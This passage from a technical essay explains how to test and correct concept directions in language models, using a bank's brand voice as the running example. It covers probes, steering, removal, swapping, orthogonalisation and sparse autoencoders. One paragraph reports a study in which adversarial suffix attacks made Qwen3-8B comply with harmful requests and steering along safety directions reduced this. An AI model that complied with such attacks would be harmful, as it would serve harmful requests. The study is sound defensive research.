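The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two probes share their negatives. If the averages of the positives, the false positives and the negatives differed only by independent random noise of equal size, subtracting the negative average from each of the other two would still give directions with a cosine of about 0.5 in a space with many dimensions. The second probe's positives are also false positives of the standard probe, and selecting them this way pulls the two directions closer together. These probes used logistic regression instead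 of averages, so the size of the effect may differ, but much of the 0.62 could come from how the probes were built.

Shared negatives can't explain the 74%, because directions made of noise would be right only half the time. But some of the features the second probes learned may be part of the concept. The false positives for dogs seem to have been images with features of living animals, and a dog has to be an animal. So we can't conclude that correlated features account for 24 of the standard probes' 31 points above chance.

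In a more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that didn't contain the object. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for the standard probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference in means. Part of the drop may have occurred because objects pasted into new scenes look odd. However, the accuracy of directions trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% on the same images, so the standard probes must have relied heavily on backgrounds.

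More examples helped the standard probes but not the difference in means. If 99 of 100 positives share a correlated feature, the one exception barely changes their average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that exception. This puts the difference in means at a disadvantage for scoring, and perhaps for steering, where it has otherwise done well.

The directions still captured something about the intended concepts. A small step along the direction for dogs raised ResNet50's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. The directions seem to mix each concept with its usual surroundings.

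### From images to text

The percentages probably don't apply to text, because the object and background in a photo can be replaced separately, while a reply's voice runs through every sentence. The reasoning still applies, because with any model, you can't use held-out examples from the same source to distinguish a concept from a feature that always accompanies it.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) provides closer evidence. Klein trained many kinds of probe on two language models, using text in which the target concept was correlated with another attribute. In the first of four settings, the target was a person's occupation and the other attribute was gender. In the next two, the target was the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the other attribute was negation or first-person framing. In the fourth, the target and the other attribute were people's opinions of two aspects of the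 same thing. Klein measured how much each probe's score depended on the other attribute when the target stayed fixed, and how much the score changed when an edit changed only that attribute.

In three of the four settings, probes with statistically equivalent AUROCs differed up to several-fold in their sensitivity to the other attribute. Higher accuracy did not reliably go with lower sensitivity, since the rank correlation between them was positive in some settings and negative in others. A company that picks its most accurate candidate direction may therefore get one that depends heavily on length or topic.

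### Entangled directions

The same problem can arise between two concepts that each have a direction. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give a formal definition. A direction v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

x₂⁺ · v₁ > x₂⁻ · v₁

for every positive example x₂⁺ and every negative example x₂⁻ of the second concept. If the direction for "red" is entangled with "triangle", for instance, every image with a triangle scores higher for redness than every image without one.

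This is a strict condition, equivalent to an AUROC of 1. Concept directions don't usually meet it even for their own concept, since the classifiers behind them typically reach 80–95% accuracy. In practice it makes more sense to treat entanglement as a matter of degree and measure it by how far the AUROC is above 0.5.

Nicolson and colleagues test for entanglement by computing several directions for each concept and averaging the cosines between directions for different concepts. If the second concept's direction is the difference between the means of its two groups, the cosine determines how far apart those means lie along the first concept's direction. This study uses classifier weights instead, so the cosine indicates that separation less reliably, because the weights may include features that only cancel noise.

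One experiment compared three models, each trained on a different dataset of synthetic images of coloured shapes. In the first dataset, colour and shape were independent. In the second, all red shapes were triangles, and in the third, red and triangle occurred only together. The cosine between the directions for red and triangle showed no positive association in the first model and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between two directions for the same concept. The negative examples resembled each model's training images, so the experiment may not separate a correlation in the examples from one in the model.

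Directions for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosines with each other. The direction for red therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green". This is harmless if every shape has one colour, but it would mislead if a shape could have two.

Entanglement can also lead to false conclusions about what a model uses. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often a small step along each direction raised the second model's output for "striped triangle". A step along the red direction often raised it, although colour was irrelevant to the class. The model had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The red direction raised the output because it partly pointed towards triangles.

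In a medical example, the choice of negatives gave opposite concepts slightly similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues computed directions for features of skin lesions, including regular and irregular blood vessels. With random negatives, accuracy for such clinical concepts was only 50–65%. It rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images without the feature. But the directions for regular and irregular vessels then had a cosine of 0.11, while the direction for regular vessels had a zero or negative cosine with that of every other concept. The two vessel directions were probably similar because they were computed with the same negatives.

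Simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the first number in a representation records whether vessels are visible and the second how regular they are. If lesions without vessels average (0, 0), those with regular vessels (2, 1) and those with irregular vessels (2, −1), the two directions have a cosine of

(2 × 2 − 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.6

Both mostly mean "vessels are visible". A company would get the same result if it computed directions for "too formal" and "too casual" with its approved replies as the negatives for both, because each direction would include whatever generally distinguishes faulty replies from approved ones.

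### Logical validity and plausibility

Language models also mix concepts that are separate by definition. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of them is true. For example, the argument "all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is false.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested how well ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judge the validity of such arguments. Its 1,280 arguments covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. Half had plausible conclusions, meaning ones that are true in the real world, and half had implausible ones. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61% of those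 with an implausible one. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 68% of those with plausible ones.

For each model, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction as the difference in means between arguments the model classified as valid and those it classified as invalid, and a plausibility direction from separate statements it classified as true or false. In the two models they report most fully, the two directions had an average cosine of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the layers where steering worked. Directions for two other yes-or-no distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and broader versus narrower terms, had average cosines of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

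Steering gave a similar result. In nine of the ten models, steering with the plausibility vector at one or more layers reversed more than three-quarters of the judgements about validity. Steering with the validity vector could also reverse judgements about plausibility. The bias is the average gap in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility matched their validity and those where it didn't. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine went with an increase of about 5.6 percentage points in this bias.

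The model's own labels could have produced some of the overlap. If a model tends to label invalid arguments as valid when their conclusions are plausible, its "valid" group will contain too many plausible conclusions. The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that 67% of the test arguments it labelled valid had plausible conclusions, against 38% of those it labelled invalid. Plausibility was therefore correlated with the model's labels, even though the original dataset was balanced.

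It probably isn't the main cause. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned step by step before answering, it made few mistakes, and the two proportions were nearly equal, at 53% and 49%. But across the ten models, reasoning did not significantly change the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions. Reasoning did greatly reduce the bias, so a model can have entangled directions and still mostly judge correctly.

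The overlap might also arise because the two directions share a general component for endorsement. "Valid" and "true" both endorse what the model has just read, and the researchers read the hidden states immediately before the answer. The two comparison tasks would not necessarily have this component. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest instead that the overlap comes from training data, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, but they didn't test this. On either account, the model's representations of the two concepts overlap even when the examples are balanced. A company could face the same problem if a model represented the company's dry, precise voice together with rudeness.

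### When the text changes

A defender of the usual inference can accept much of this and still argue that a correlated feature is good enough while the correlation holds. A company that wants to flag off-brand replies doesn't need to know why the score works. Besides, brand voice may just be a set of habits, such as short sentences, certain greetings and a preferred vocabulary. A direction that tracks the whole set would then be well aligned with the concept.

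A correlated feature can work well for scoring more text from the same source, but the correlation can end abruptly. Suppose 95% of on-brand replies and 10% of off-brand ones open with a particular greeting. A score that detects only the greeting is 92.5% accurate on a balanced test set. If the company then adds the greeting to its template, every reply passes and accuracy drops to 50%. Using the score can also break the correlation. Picking the highest-scoring draft, steering along the direction, and showing writers their scores would all make the greeting more common without necessarily improving the voice.

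A direction can also work less well on text from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. On held-out texts similar to the training texts, the probes' average agreement with the true scores was 0.587, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On new collections it fell to 0.379, and their advantage over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The study suggests that the probes had overfitted to features such as language and topic. A company can test step 4, rather than assume it, by labelling a small sample from each new source.

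Even the format of a question can matter. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect. They presented each relation through worked examples in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in all, and used four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

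They built vectors by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. For "function vectors", they chose the heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when inserted into the model's run on a scrambled prompt. For "concept vectors", they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. In all four models, the five highest-ranked heads for function vectors did not overlap with the five for concept vectors.

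Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine of 0.90, so they reflected the format much more than the relation. The corresponding mean for concept vectors was 0.55, so they also retained some information about format.

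Opiełka and colleagues observed the difference when they used the vectors for steering. They gave Llama-3.1-70B an English prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, followed by the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave 2% probability to "sweet" and 49% to the start of a French translation. The table shows which continuation's probability rose most when they added an antonym vector from each format, and by how many percentage points.

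| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Results were generally similar on other prompts. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation, which would limit their use for introducing a new style.

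The near-right angles could occur even if the model represents each relation the same way in every format. Suppose every function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, at right angles to each other. If two different relations in the same format have a cosine of 0.90, the format part accounts for 90% of the vector's squared length. The same relation in two unrelated formats would then have a cosine of only 0.10, even with an identical relation part.

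A direction from a contrast set partly avoids this problem. If the positives and negatives have the same format, subtracting their averages cancels the component due to format, which a function vector keeps. The company's direction may therefore transfer to a new format better than the function vectors did, as long as the approved and rejected replies contain the same mix of emails and chat messages.

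## Testing and correcting a direction

Several tests can help show whether a direction follows the intended concept or a correlated feature. The table lists nine, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Some feature separates the classes in similar texts | Which feature it is |
| Shuffled labels | The accuracy isn't due to chance or to picking the best layer | Which feature it is |
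| Baseline using only words and length | The direction adds something to simple surface features | Other correlated features |
| Crossed examples | The direction follows the concept when a known correlate disagrees | Correlates that nobody thought of |
| New source | The score works on other topics, authors or formats | Correlates common to both sources |
| Random directions of equal length | Most directions wouldn't give the same result | Whether another concept's direction would |
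| Steering | Adding the direction changes the output as intended | What else changes |
| Removal | Little linear information about the label remains without the direction | Whether the direction contains other things too |
| Swapping between matched texts | The direction carries the difference that the later layers use | Whether it carries other differences too |

A company that only wants to score replies can stop testing after it has compared its direction with random ones. Steering, removal and swapping change hidden states, so these tests matter more to a company that wants to rewrite replies.

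### Tests on labelled text

A direction can classify well even when another sample of examples would give a quite different direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had two language models write about 2 million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. Each pair has 1,000 stories per side, matched for setting, genre and language. With 8 stories per side, the difference in means had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 on held-out stories, depending on the model, but two directions computed from separate samples of that size had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity to at least 0.91.

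The company can run the same check by splitting its 400 replies in half and computing a direction from each half. If the cosine between the two directions is low, the direction depends heavily on which replies are in the set, even if both directions classify well. Real replies vary more than matched stories, so the company may need more than 128 on each side.

To test whether the AUROC could be due to chance, the company can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, because picking the best of many layers inflates the AUROC. If the real AUROC is higher than those of all 99 shuffled runs, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. A direction that tracks only the email sign-off would also pass this test, because the sign-off predicts the labels.

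For comparison, Scherbakov and colleagues built a classifier for each concept using only the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases in the English stories, without hidden states. Their median AUROC was 0.986, about the same as the hidden-state directions achieved with 128 stories. Ignoring the 107 most common function words hardly changed this, and shuffling the labels lowered it to 0.48–0.50. Although the stories match in setting, their vocabulary differs. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one.

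High accuracy on these stories is therefore little evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary. It would be stronger evidence for concepts that are harder to tell apart by their words, such as egoism and altruism, where the word classifier's AUROC was 0.719. The company should compare its direction with word counts and length in the same way. If the direction does no better, word counts take less compute and are easier to explain.

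### Masking the typical words

Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether the directions depend on a few typical words. For ten concepts, they replaced the 30 words most characteristic of each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place", then recomputed the direction in Qwen3-8B. The new direction's cosine with the original was 0.94 to 0.98 for eight of the ten concepts, 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". Replacing 60 other words left the cosine at 0.98 or higher.

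They conclude that most of the directions capture the concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. The result rules out dependence on a handful of words, since a cosine of 0.95 means that about 90% of the new direction's squared length lies along the old one. But 60 words are a small part of a vocabulary, and their synonyms remain in the text. Running the word classifier on the masked stories would show whether enough vocabulary remains that the direction could still be lexical.

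### Crossed examples and new sources

Crossed examples have either the concept or a suspected correlate, but not both. For brand voice and length, these would be short on-brand replies and long off-brand ones. Klein applies the same principle by editing a single attribute, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues apply it by replacing backgrounds.

The earlier example of voice and length shows how much difference this can make. Approved replies were 2 units higher on voice and 3 units longer, so the difference in means was (2, 3). If both features have a variance of 1 and normal distributions, this direction has an AUROC of 0.995 on ordinary held-out replies. In a crossed set, on-brand replies are 2 units higher on voice but 3 units shorter. Along the same direction, their average score is now

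(2 × 2 − 3 × 3) / √13 = −1.39

relative to the off-brand replies, and the AUROC drops to 0.16. A direction that follows only voice scores 0.92 on both sets. The company would therefore choose the wrong direction if it looked only at ordinary held-out accuracy.

Crossed examples may be rare in the company's records, but editors could write a few dozen if they know which correlate to cross. Testing on a new source can reveal a problem even if no one has identified its cause.

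Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time and tested each direction on the missing group. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case. The directions changed more than the accuracy did, with a median cosine of about 0.87 between directions from the two writing models' stories. All the stories came from the same set of instructions, so a correlate those instructions encourage would be present in every group.

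They then searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for natural examples. For each concept and its opposite, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each source and asked an LLM judge whether the phrases with the strongest scores expressed that concept or opposite. The judge accepted about half. This shows that the directions can find real examples, but the test covers only the top 0.1% of texts. A company that scores every reply also needs accurate rankings for replies with middling scores.

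Even a question in the prompt can shift a direction's scores, as a new source of text can. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) computed directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They read the scores during 100 conversations per model, then asked the model to rate its own state from 0 to 9. This question shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much.

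The rating question changed the ranking of the scores as well as their average, so moving the threshold by 3.1 standard deviations wouldn't correct for it. The scores at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. When the rating question replaced an ordinary message, the score at the start of the reply had a median correlation of only 0.12 with the score at the same point after the original message. If the company sets a threshold on replies alone, it can't assume that the score will work after it adds a question about voice.

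### Random directions

Some results look good only because nobody has compared them with a random direction. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, from 2023, compared several ways to find a direction in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 assistant. The dataset contains pairs of sentences, with a label showing which one describes the more pleasant event. For example, forgetting to wear a virus-proof mask is worse on a visit to a nursing home than to a pet store. On about 4,800 test examples, the direction from logistic regression was right about 83% of the time. A direction made by subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love", without any training data, was right about 78% of the time.

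Random directions reached about 60% in the later layers. The researchers oriented every direction towards the pleasant side, which gives even a useless one an advantage, but with 4,800 examples this should be less than one percentage point. The rest of the gap above 50% is probably because pleasantness affects so much of the representation that many directions pick up some of it. The 83% should therefore be compared with 60% rather than 50%, which makes the gain about 23 points.

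In steering tests, the random vectors should have the same length as the concept vector, because a longer vector tends to change the output more, whatever its direction. Martorell and Bianchi steered models along each concept's direction while asking them to rate that state. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. In two small Llama models, they also tried 20 random directions of equal length. The concept direction had a larger effect than any of the random ones in four of eight combinations.

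A direction no different from the random ones would come first 1 time in 21, so coming first in four of the eight combinations is much better than chance. But in the other four, at least one random direction had as large an effect. The company would miss this if it only tested whether its own direction had an effect greater than zero.

Random directions also changed the interpretation of one of Scherbakov and colleagues' results. They studied attacks that add a string of apparently meaningless tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. Qwen3-8B's replies to these attacks had an average harmfulness of 0.527 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along safety-related directions reduced this to 0.079, and steering along random ones reduced it to 0.377. About a third of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the concept, perhaps because such finely tuned strings stop working after almost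 any disturbance. In Llama-3.1-8B, random directions lowered the average only from 0.340 to 0.332, while the safety directions lowered it to 0.201.

A concept vector could outperform random vectors just because it lies where hidden states normally vary, so random vectors may be too weak a baseline. Hidden states vary little along most random directions, and the model partly cancels pushes along them. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) in one of Qwen3-8B's early layers cancelled about 34% of a push along a typical random direction but only 19% along a typical concept direction.

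A harder test is to compare a direction with directions for other concepts. When Martorell and Bianchi compared each self-rating with all four directions, the matching direction had the strongest association in 9 of 32 cases, barely more than the 8 expected from picking at random. They attribute this mainly to the ratings, because the directions passed separate checks. The company could likewise test whether directions for politeness or formality rank its replies as well as the brand direction does.

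### Steering as a test

Martorell and Bianchi also used steering to check whether their directions matched the concepts. They steered one reply towards each concept and another away from it, then asked an LLM judge which reply sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. The judge chose the intended reply 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%.

Comparing two replies steered in opposite directions makes the difference easier to detect, but it doesn't show whether steering worked both ways. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, wagers rose whichever way they steered, so the company should compare each steered reply with an unsteered one. The judge should also rate length, topic and other aspects of tone, because steering with a direction that contains both voice and length will change both.

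The utility experiments showed again that the best classifier can steer badly. For each of 500 sentence openings, the researchers generated continuations steered in both directions and used a sentiment classifier to check which was more positive. Logistic regression had been the most accurate method, but it steered much worse than the others in the later layers. The researchers suggest that it had relied on spurious correlations. It may also have given weight to features that only cancel noise, as in the earlier worked example.

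Steering can also make a model use a concept's typical words without expressing the concept better. Scherbakov and colleagues counted how often 20 typical words for each of 20 concepts appeared in Qwen3-8B's replies. They scored steering as in AxBench, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Steering strength | Typical words, share of all words | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87% | not given |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
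| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

Doubling the strength from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the use of words typical of the concept by 41% but barely changed the steering score. Across the 20 concepts, the correlation between the increase in these words and the steering score was only 0.36. Part of the increase may be repetition. In the main steering experiment, about 17% of Qwen3-8B's replies were highly repetitive when the researchers steered towards the concept at strength 0.5 in the best layer. A company that judges steering by counting brand phrases could easily choose too high a strength.

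### Removing a direction

Removal tests how much information about the label remains without the direction. To remove a unit vector u from a hidden state h, we compute

h' = h − (h · u)u

which sets the projection score to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. We then train a new classifier on the altered states. If it can still predict the labels, the direction didn't contain all the linear information about them.

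In the utility experiments, removing either the logistic regression direction or the direction from "love" and "hate" had no detectable effect on a new classifier, because many other directions still contained the information. Removing the difference in means worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept, and PCA of pair differences also did well. The researchers made the test stricter by training the new classifier on examples they hadn't used to find the direction. When they used the same examples for both, accuracy fell to chance even though some information remained.

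The success of the difference in means is partly guaranteed. Whatever the difference consists of, removing it makes the averages of the two groups equal, so a linear classifier has no average difference to use. In the example of voice and length, removing the direction (2, 3) passes the test even though this direction follows length more than voice. Removing the pure voice axis fails because the replies still differ by 3 units of length.

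The result reverses if the test replies have equal lengths, so that the groups differ by (2, 0). Removing the voice axis then leaves no difference between the group averages, while removing the direction of (2, 3) leaves them 1.66 units apart, down from 2. The company should therefore run removal tests on balanced replies, because tests on unbalanced replies favour directions that include the correlates.

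### Swapping between matched texts

Swapping takes the hidden state for one text and replaces its component along the direction with the component from another text, leaving the rest unchanged. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, used it to study gender in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. He ran the model on pairs of texts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", swapped the component along a proposed gender direction, and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved towards those for the other text. If the direction captures everything about gender that the later layers use, the predictions should match those for the other text.

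The new hidden state is

h' = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · u)u

Replacing one text's component with another's is a form of steering in which a real pair of texts sets the strength, so the push is less likely to be excessive. In the earlier two-number example, replacing the component of the reply at (1, −2) with that of the reply at (2, 1) is the same as steering with a strength of 3.

Ordinary probes did badly on this test, and the example in which the better classifier gave the worse vector shows how that can happen. Suppose two matched replies differ by (1, 0), which is one unit of voice and no difference in length. The better classifier's direction was (0.78, −0.62), so swapping along it changes the hidden state by (0.61, −0.49). This covers only 61% of the difference in voice and adds an unwanted difference in length.

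Fabien got better results from a method that searches for the direction whose swap works best. The direction he found using only English sentences also worked on French ones. He later became less enthusiastic about the method. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped names and pronouns, where the difference in means still did reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests.

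Swapping requires texts that differ only in the concept, which are easy to write for gender but hard for brand voice. A direction can also pass this test even if it captures more than the concept, since swapping the entire hidden state would always succeed. Fabien therefore also swapped the component in sentences about unrelated subjects, where the output shouldn't change.

### Rewriting and balancing the examples

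If a test reveals a correlated feature, the safest correction is usually to change the examples. Editors can rewrite rejected replies in the house voice without changing their content or length. A language model can do this cheaply. Scherbakov and colleagues paid about $0.48 per pair of concepts for 2,000 stories. But a direction built from a model's rewrites captures the model's version of the brand's voice, so editors would have to approve the rewrites.

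The company can also balance the replies it already has. Suppose 150 of the 200 approved replies are long and 50 are short, while 50 of the rejected ones are long and 150 are short. Keeping 50 of each of the four kinds removes the correlation between length and approval but discards half the data.

Joint estimation uses all 400. It fits the equation from the previous section,

x = m + aC + bF

with both labels at once, where C records whether a reply is on-brand and F whether it is long. The vector a is then the effect of voice among replies of the same length, and b is the effect of length among replies with the same voice. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the plain difference in means on these replies is (2, 1), while joint estimation recovers (1, 0) on average.

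Correlation between the two labels makes the estimate of a less precise. If the correlation is r, N examples give the same precision as N(1 − r²) balanced ones. Here r = 0.5, so the 400 replies are equivalent to 300 balanced ones, whereas discarding replies to balance the set would leave 200. If 95% of approved replies and 5% of rejected ones were long, r would be 0.9 and the 400 replies would be equivalent to 76 balanced ones. If the correlation were perfect, a could not be estimated.

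The same approach works when the unwanted feature needs more than one direction. If topic has six categories, for example, the regression estimates one vector for voice and five for the differences between topics. Those five vectors span the unwanted subspace. This avoids attributing to voice the differences that the topic labels explain, as long as the effects of topic and voice are additive.

### Making directions orthogonal

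Orthogonalisation corrects the direction instead of the examples. To remove the length direction u = (0, 1) from v = (2, 3), we subtract the part of v that lies along u:

v − (v · u)u = (2, 3) − 3(0, 1) = (2, 0)

The result follows only voice, which is what we want if voice has no component along u. But if the true direction is (0.8, 0.6), because length is part of how the model represents this voice, the same step leaves (0.8, 0) and discards 0.6² = 36% of the squared norm. As with toxicity and negative sentiment, we can't tell from the calculation whether the overlap belongs to the concept.

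Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, orthogonalised many directions at once for image classifiers. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photos with labels for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often occur together because both are common in photos of men, and their directions were similar. The method starts from directions fitted separately and minimises

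L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term measures how well the directions fit their labels. C is a matrix with one unit-length direction per row, so CCᵀ contains the cosine between each pair of directions, and I is what CCᵀ would equal if every pair were perpendicular. The weight α balances fitting the labels against making the directions perpendicular. If α is too high, the directions become perpendicular but no longer match the concepts.

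After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perpendicular, and their AUROCs had fallen only slightly. Erogullari and colleagues also used the directions to edit faces with an image generator. Adding a necktie with the original directions could also add a mustache, but with the corrected ones they could add the necktie alone.

Nearly unchanged AUROCs show that the correction did little harm to detection. They don't show that each direction now follows a single concept, and neither do right angles. Suppose the three numbers in a representation stand for beard, necktie and man, and the fitted directions are (1, 0, 1) for beard and (0, 1, 1) for necktie. Their cosine is 0.5, all of it due to "man". Removing the beard direction from the necktie direction leaves

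(0, 1, 1) − 0.5(1, 0, 1) = (−0.5, 1, 0.5)

The resulting direction is perpendicular to the beard direction, but it still contains half of "man" and now contains a negative amount of beard. Adding it to a photo would add a necktie, make the face more masculine and reduce any beard.

If someone had also labelled "man" and removed it from both directions, the two directions would have been (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Orthogonalisation and joint estimation can only correct for features that someone has named and labelled. The company can remove the effect of length because it can measure length, but it won't remove the effect of a new email template if nobody remembers that the template changed.

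### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may help with features that nobody has labelled. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of feature vectors from a list of thousands:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, the d's are the feature vectors, and the f's are their strengths. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any one token, which is intended to give each remaining feature a meaning people can recognise.

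To denoise a concept direction, we run the contrast set through the SAE, find the features whose average strength differs most between the positives and the negatives, and rebuild the direction from those features alone. This discards thousands of small differences that are probably noise. The noise may be substantial with 400 replies and 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

This method doesn't remove a strong correlate. If every approved reply has the new sign-off, a feature for the sign-off would be among those that differ most, so the method would keep it. But someone can look at the texts in which each selected feature is strong, notice the sign-off, and drop that feature. This works only if the SAE has a separate feature for the sign-off. Scherbakov and colleagues point to growing evidence that SAEs often miss a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods in practical tasks.

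### Auditing many concepts together

Comparing a new direction with a large set of known ones can also reveal unsuspected correlates. Scherbakov and colleagues released their stories, so a company that uses an open model could compute the 1,036 directions and list those closest to its own.

In their results for Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference and 0.850 with care against harm. Its median cosine with the other concepts was 0.163. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even ordinary pairs of concepts overlap much more than random ones. The company should therefore compare its highest cosines with those between known concepts, not with zero.

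Much of the overlap comes from a few directions that many concepts share. Six of them account for about two-thirds of the squared length of a typical concept direction. The largest runs roughly from bad to good, from sabotage and exploitation to trust and collaboration. A direction computed from approved and rejected replies might contain a lot of this one, because editors reject replies that are rude or unhelpful as well as those that are off-brand. Comparing it only with directions for response quality wouldn't show how much of the rest is warmth, formality or caution.

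A large cosine doesn't determine which concept a direction measures. If the brand direction has a cosine of 0.8 with warmth, the brand may be warm, or the rejected replies may have come from an unusually cold writer. Editors can distinguish the two explanations with crossed examples, and can use the audit to choose which ones to write. The audit only covers the 1,036 concepts in the set, so it can't identify a change of email sign-off, which isn't among them.

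## Brand voice and writing style

A brand's voice is the pattern of wording, tone and stance that a company keeps across topics. Wording covers vocabulary and sentence length. Tone is the attitude towards the reader, which might be warm or brisk. Stance is how the company presents itself, for example whether it writes "we made a mistake" or "an error occurred". *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) defines style in general as how something is said, as opposed to what is said.

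Topic, format, sentiment and quality are often correlated with a brand's voice but aren't part of it. A bank should sound the same when it replaces a lost card and when it explains a mortgage, and its emails, chats and leaflets can share a voice. Sentiment is easier to confuse with voice because marketing copy is mostly cheerful, but a letter refusing a loan can be as on-brand as one approving it. A reply in the right voice can still be a bad one if it quotes the wrong interest rate.

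No published work appears to have tested a concept direction on a real company's copy. *An Integrated Approach for Improving Brand Consistency of Web Content* (2020) studied the tone and voice of companies' web pages, but it used a brand personality classifier rather than a concept direction. The evidence on directions comes from studies of emotions, tones, personas and individual writers, each of which only partly resembles a brand's voice.

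### On-brand compared with what

A voice direction depends on the texts that the company contrasts with its own. Suppose a model represents each text with two numbers, warmth and plainness. A fictional bank's replies average (3, 2), a competitor's (3, −1), and neutral rewrites of the bank's replies (0, 1). The two possible directions are

ours − competitor's = (0, 3)

ours − neutral = (3, 1)

The two directions have a cosine of only 0.32. The direction away from the competitor doesn't measure warmth, because both banks are equally warm, so a cold, plain reply would score as well as a warm, plain one. That direction would help a bank check whether customers could mistake its copy for the competitor's. To flag bad drafts, the bank needs negative examples that resemble the bad drafts it receives.

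A neutral rewrite by a language model also has its own style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model drafted texts from participants' bullet points. Drafts for the same participant were no more alike in style than drafts for different participants, which suggests that the model wrote in a default style. If a model writes all the bank's negative examples, the direction will include whatever distinguishes the editors' writing from the model's.

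Steering a model away from one voice doesn't necessarily move it toward the apparent opposite. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared two voices that models use to talk about themselves, a "disclaimer" voice and an "experiential" voice, and found that their difference-in-means directions were mostly different. It concludes that the two voices work more like separate controls than opposite ends of one scale. Likewise, steering the bank's model away from a bureaucratic voice may not make it warm.

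### A contrast set for a bank

The bank's editors could choose 100 customer questions, 20 each on cards, current accounts, savings, loans and mortgages. They would answer each question four times, giving 400 replies. The table shows the answers to a customer whose card payment failed.

| | On-brand | Off-brand |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Your card expired on 1 May, so the payment didn't go through. Your new one is in the post. | The payment was unsuccessful due to card expiry on 1 May. A replacement has been dispatched. |
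| Long | The same, plus: Until it arrives, you can pay with your phone. Tap Cards in the app to set it up. | The same, plus: In the interim, mobile payment remains available. Activation is via the Cards section of the application. |

The replies in each row state the same facts at about the same length. Each topic and length has as many on-brand replies as off-brand ones, so neither topic nor length can affect the difference in means unless it interacts with voice. Greetings and sign-offs should match too. Every editor should write in both voices, or the direction may capture differences between editors.

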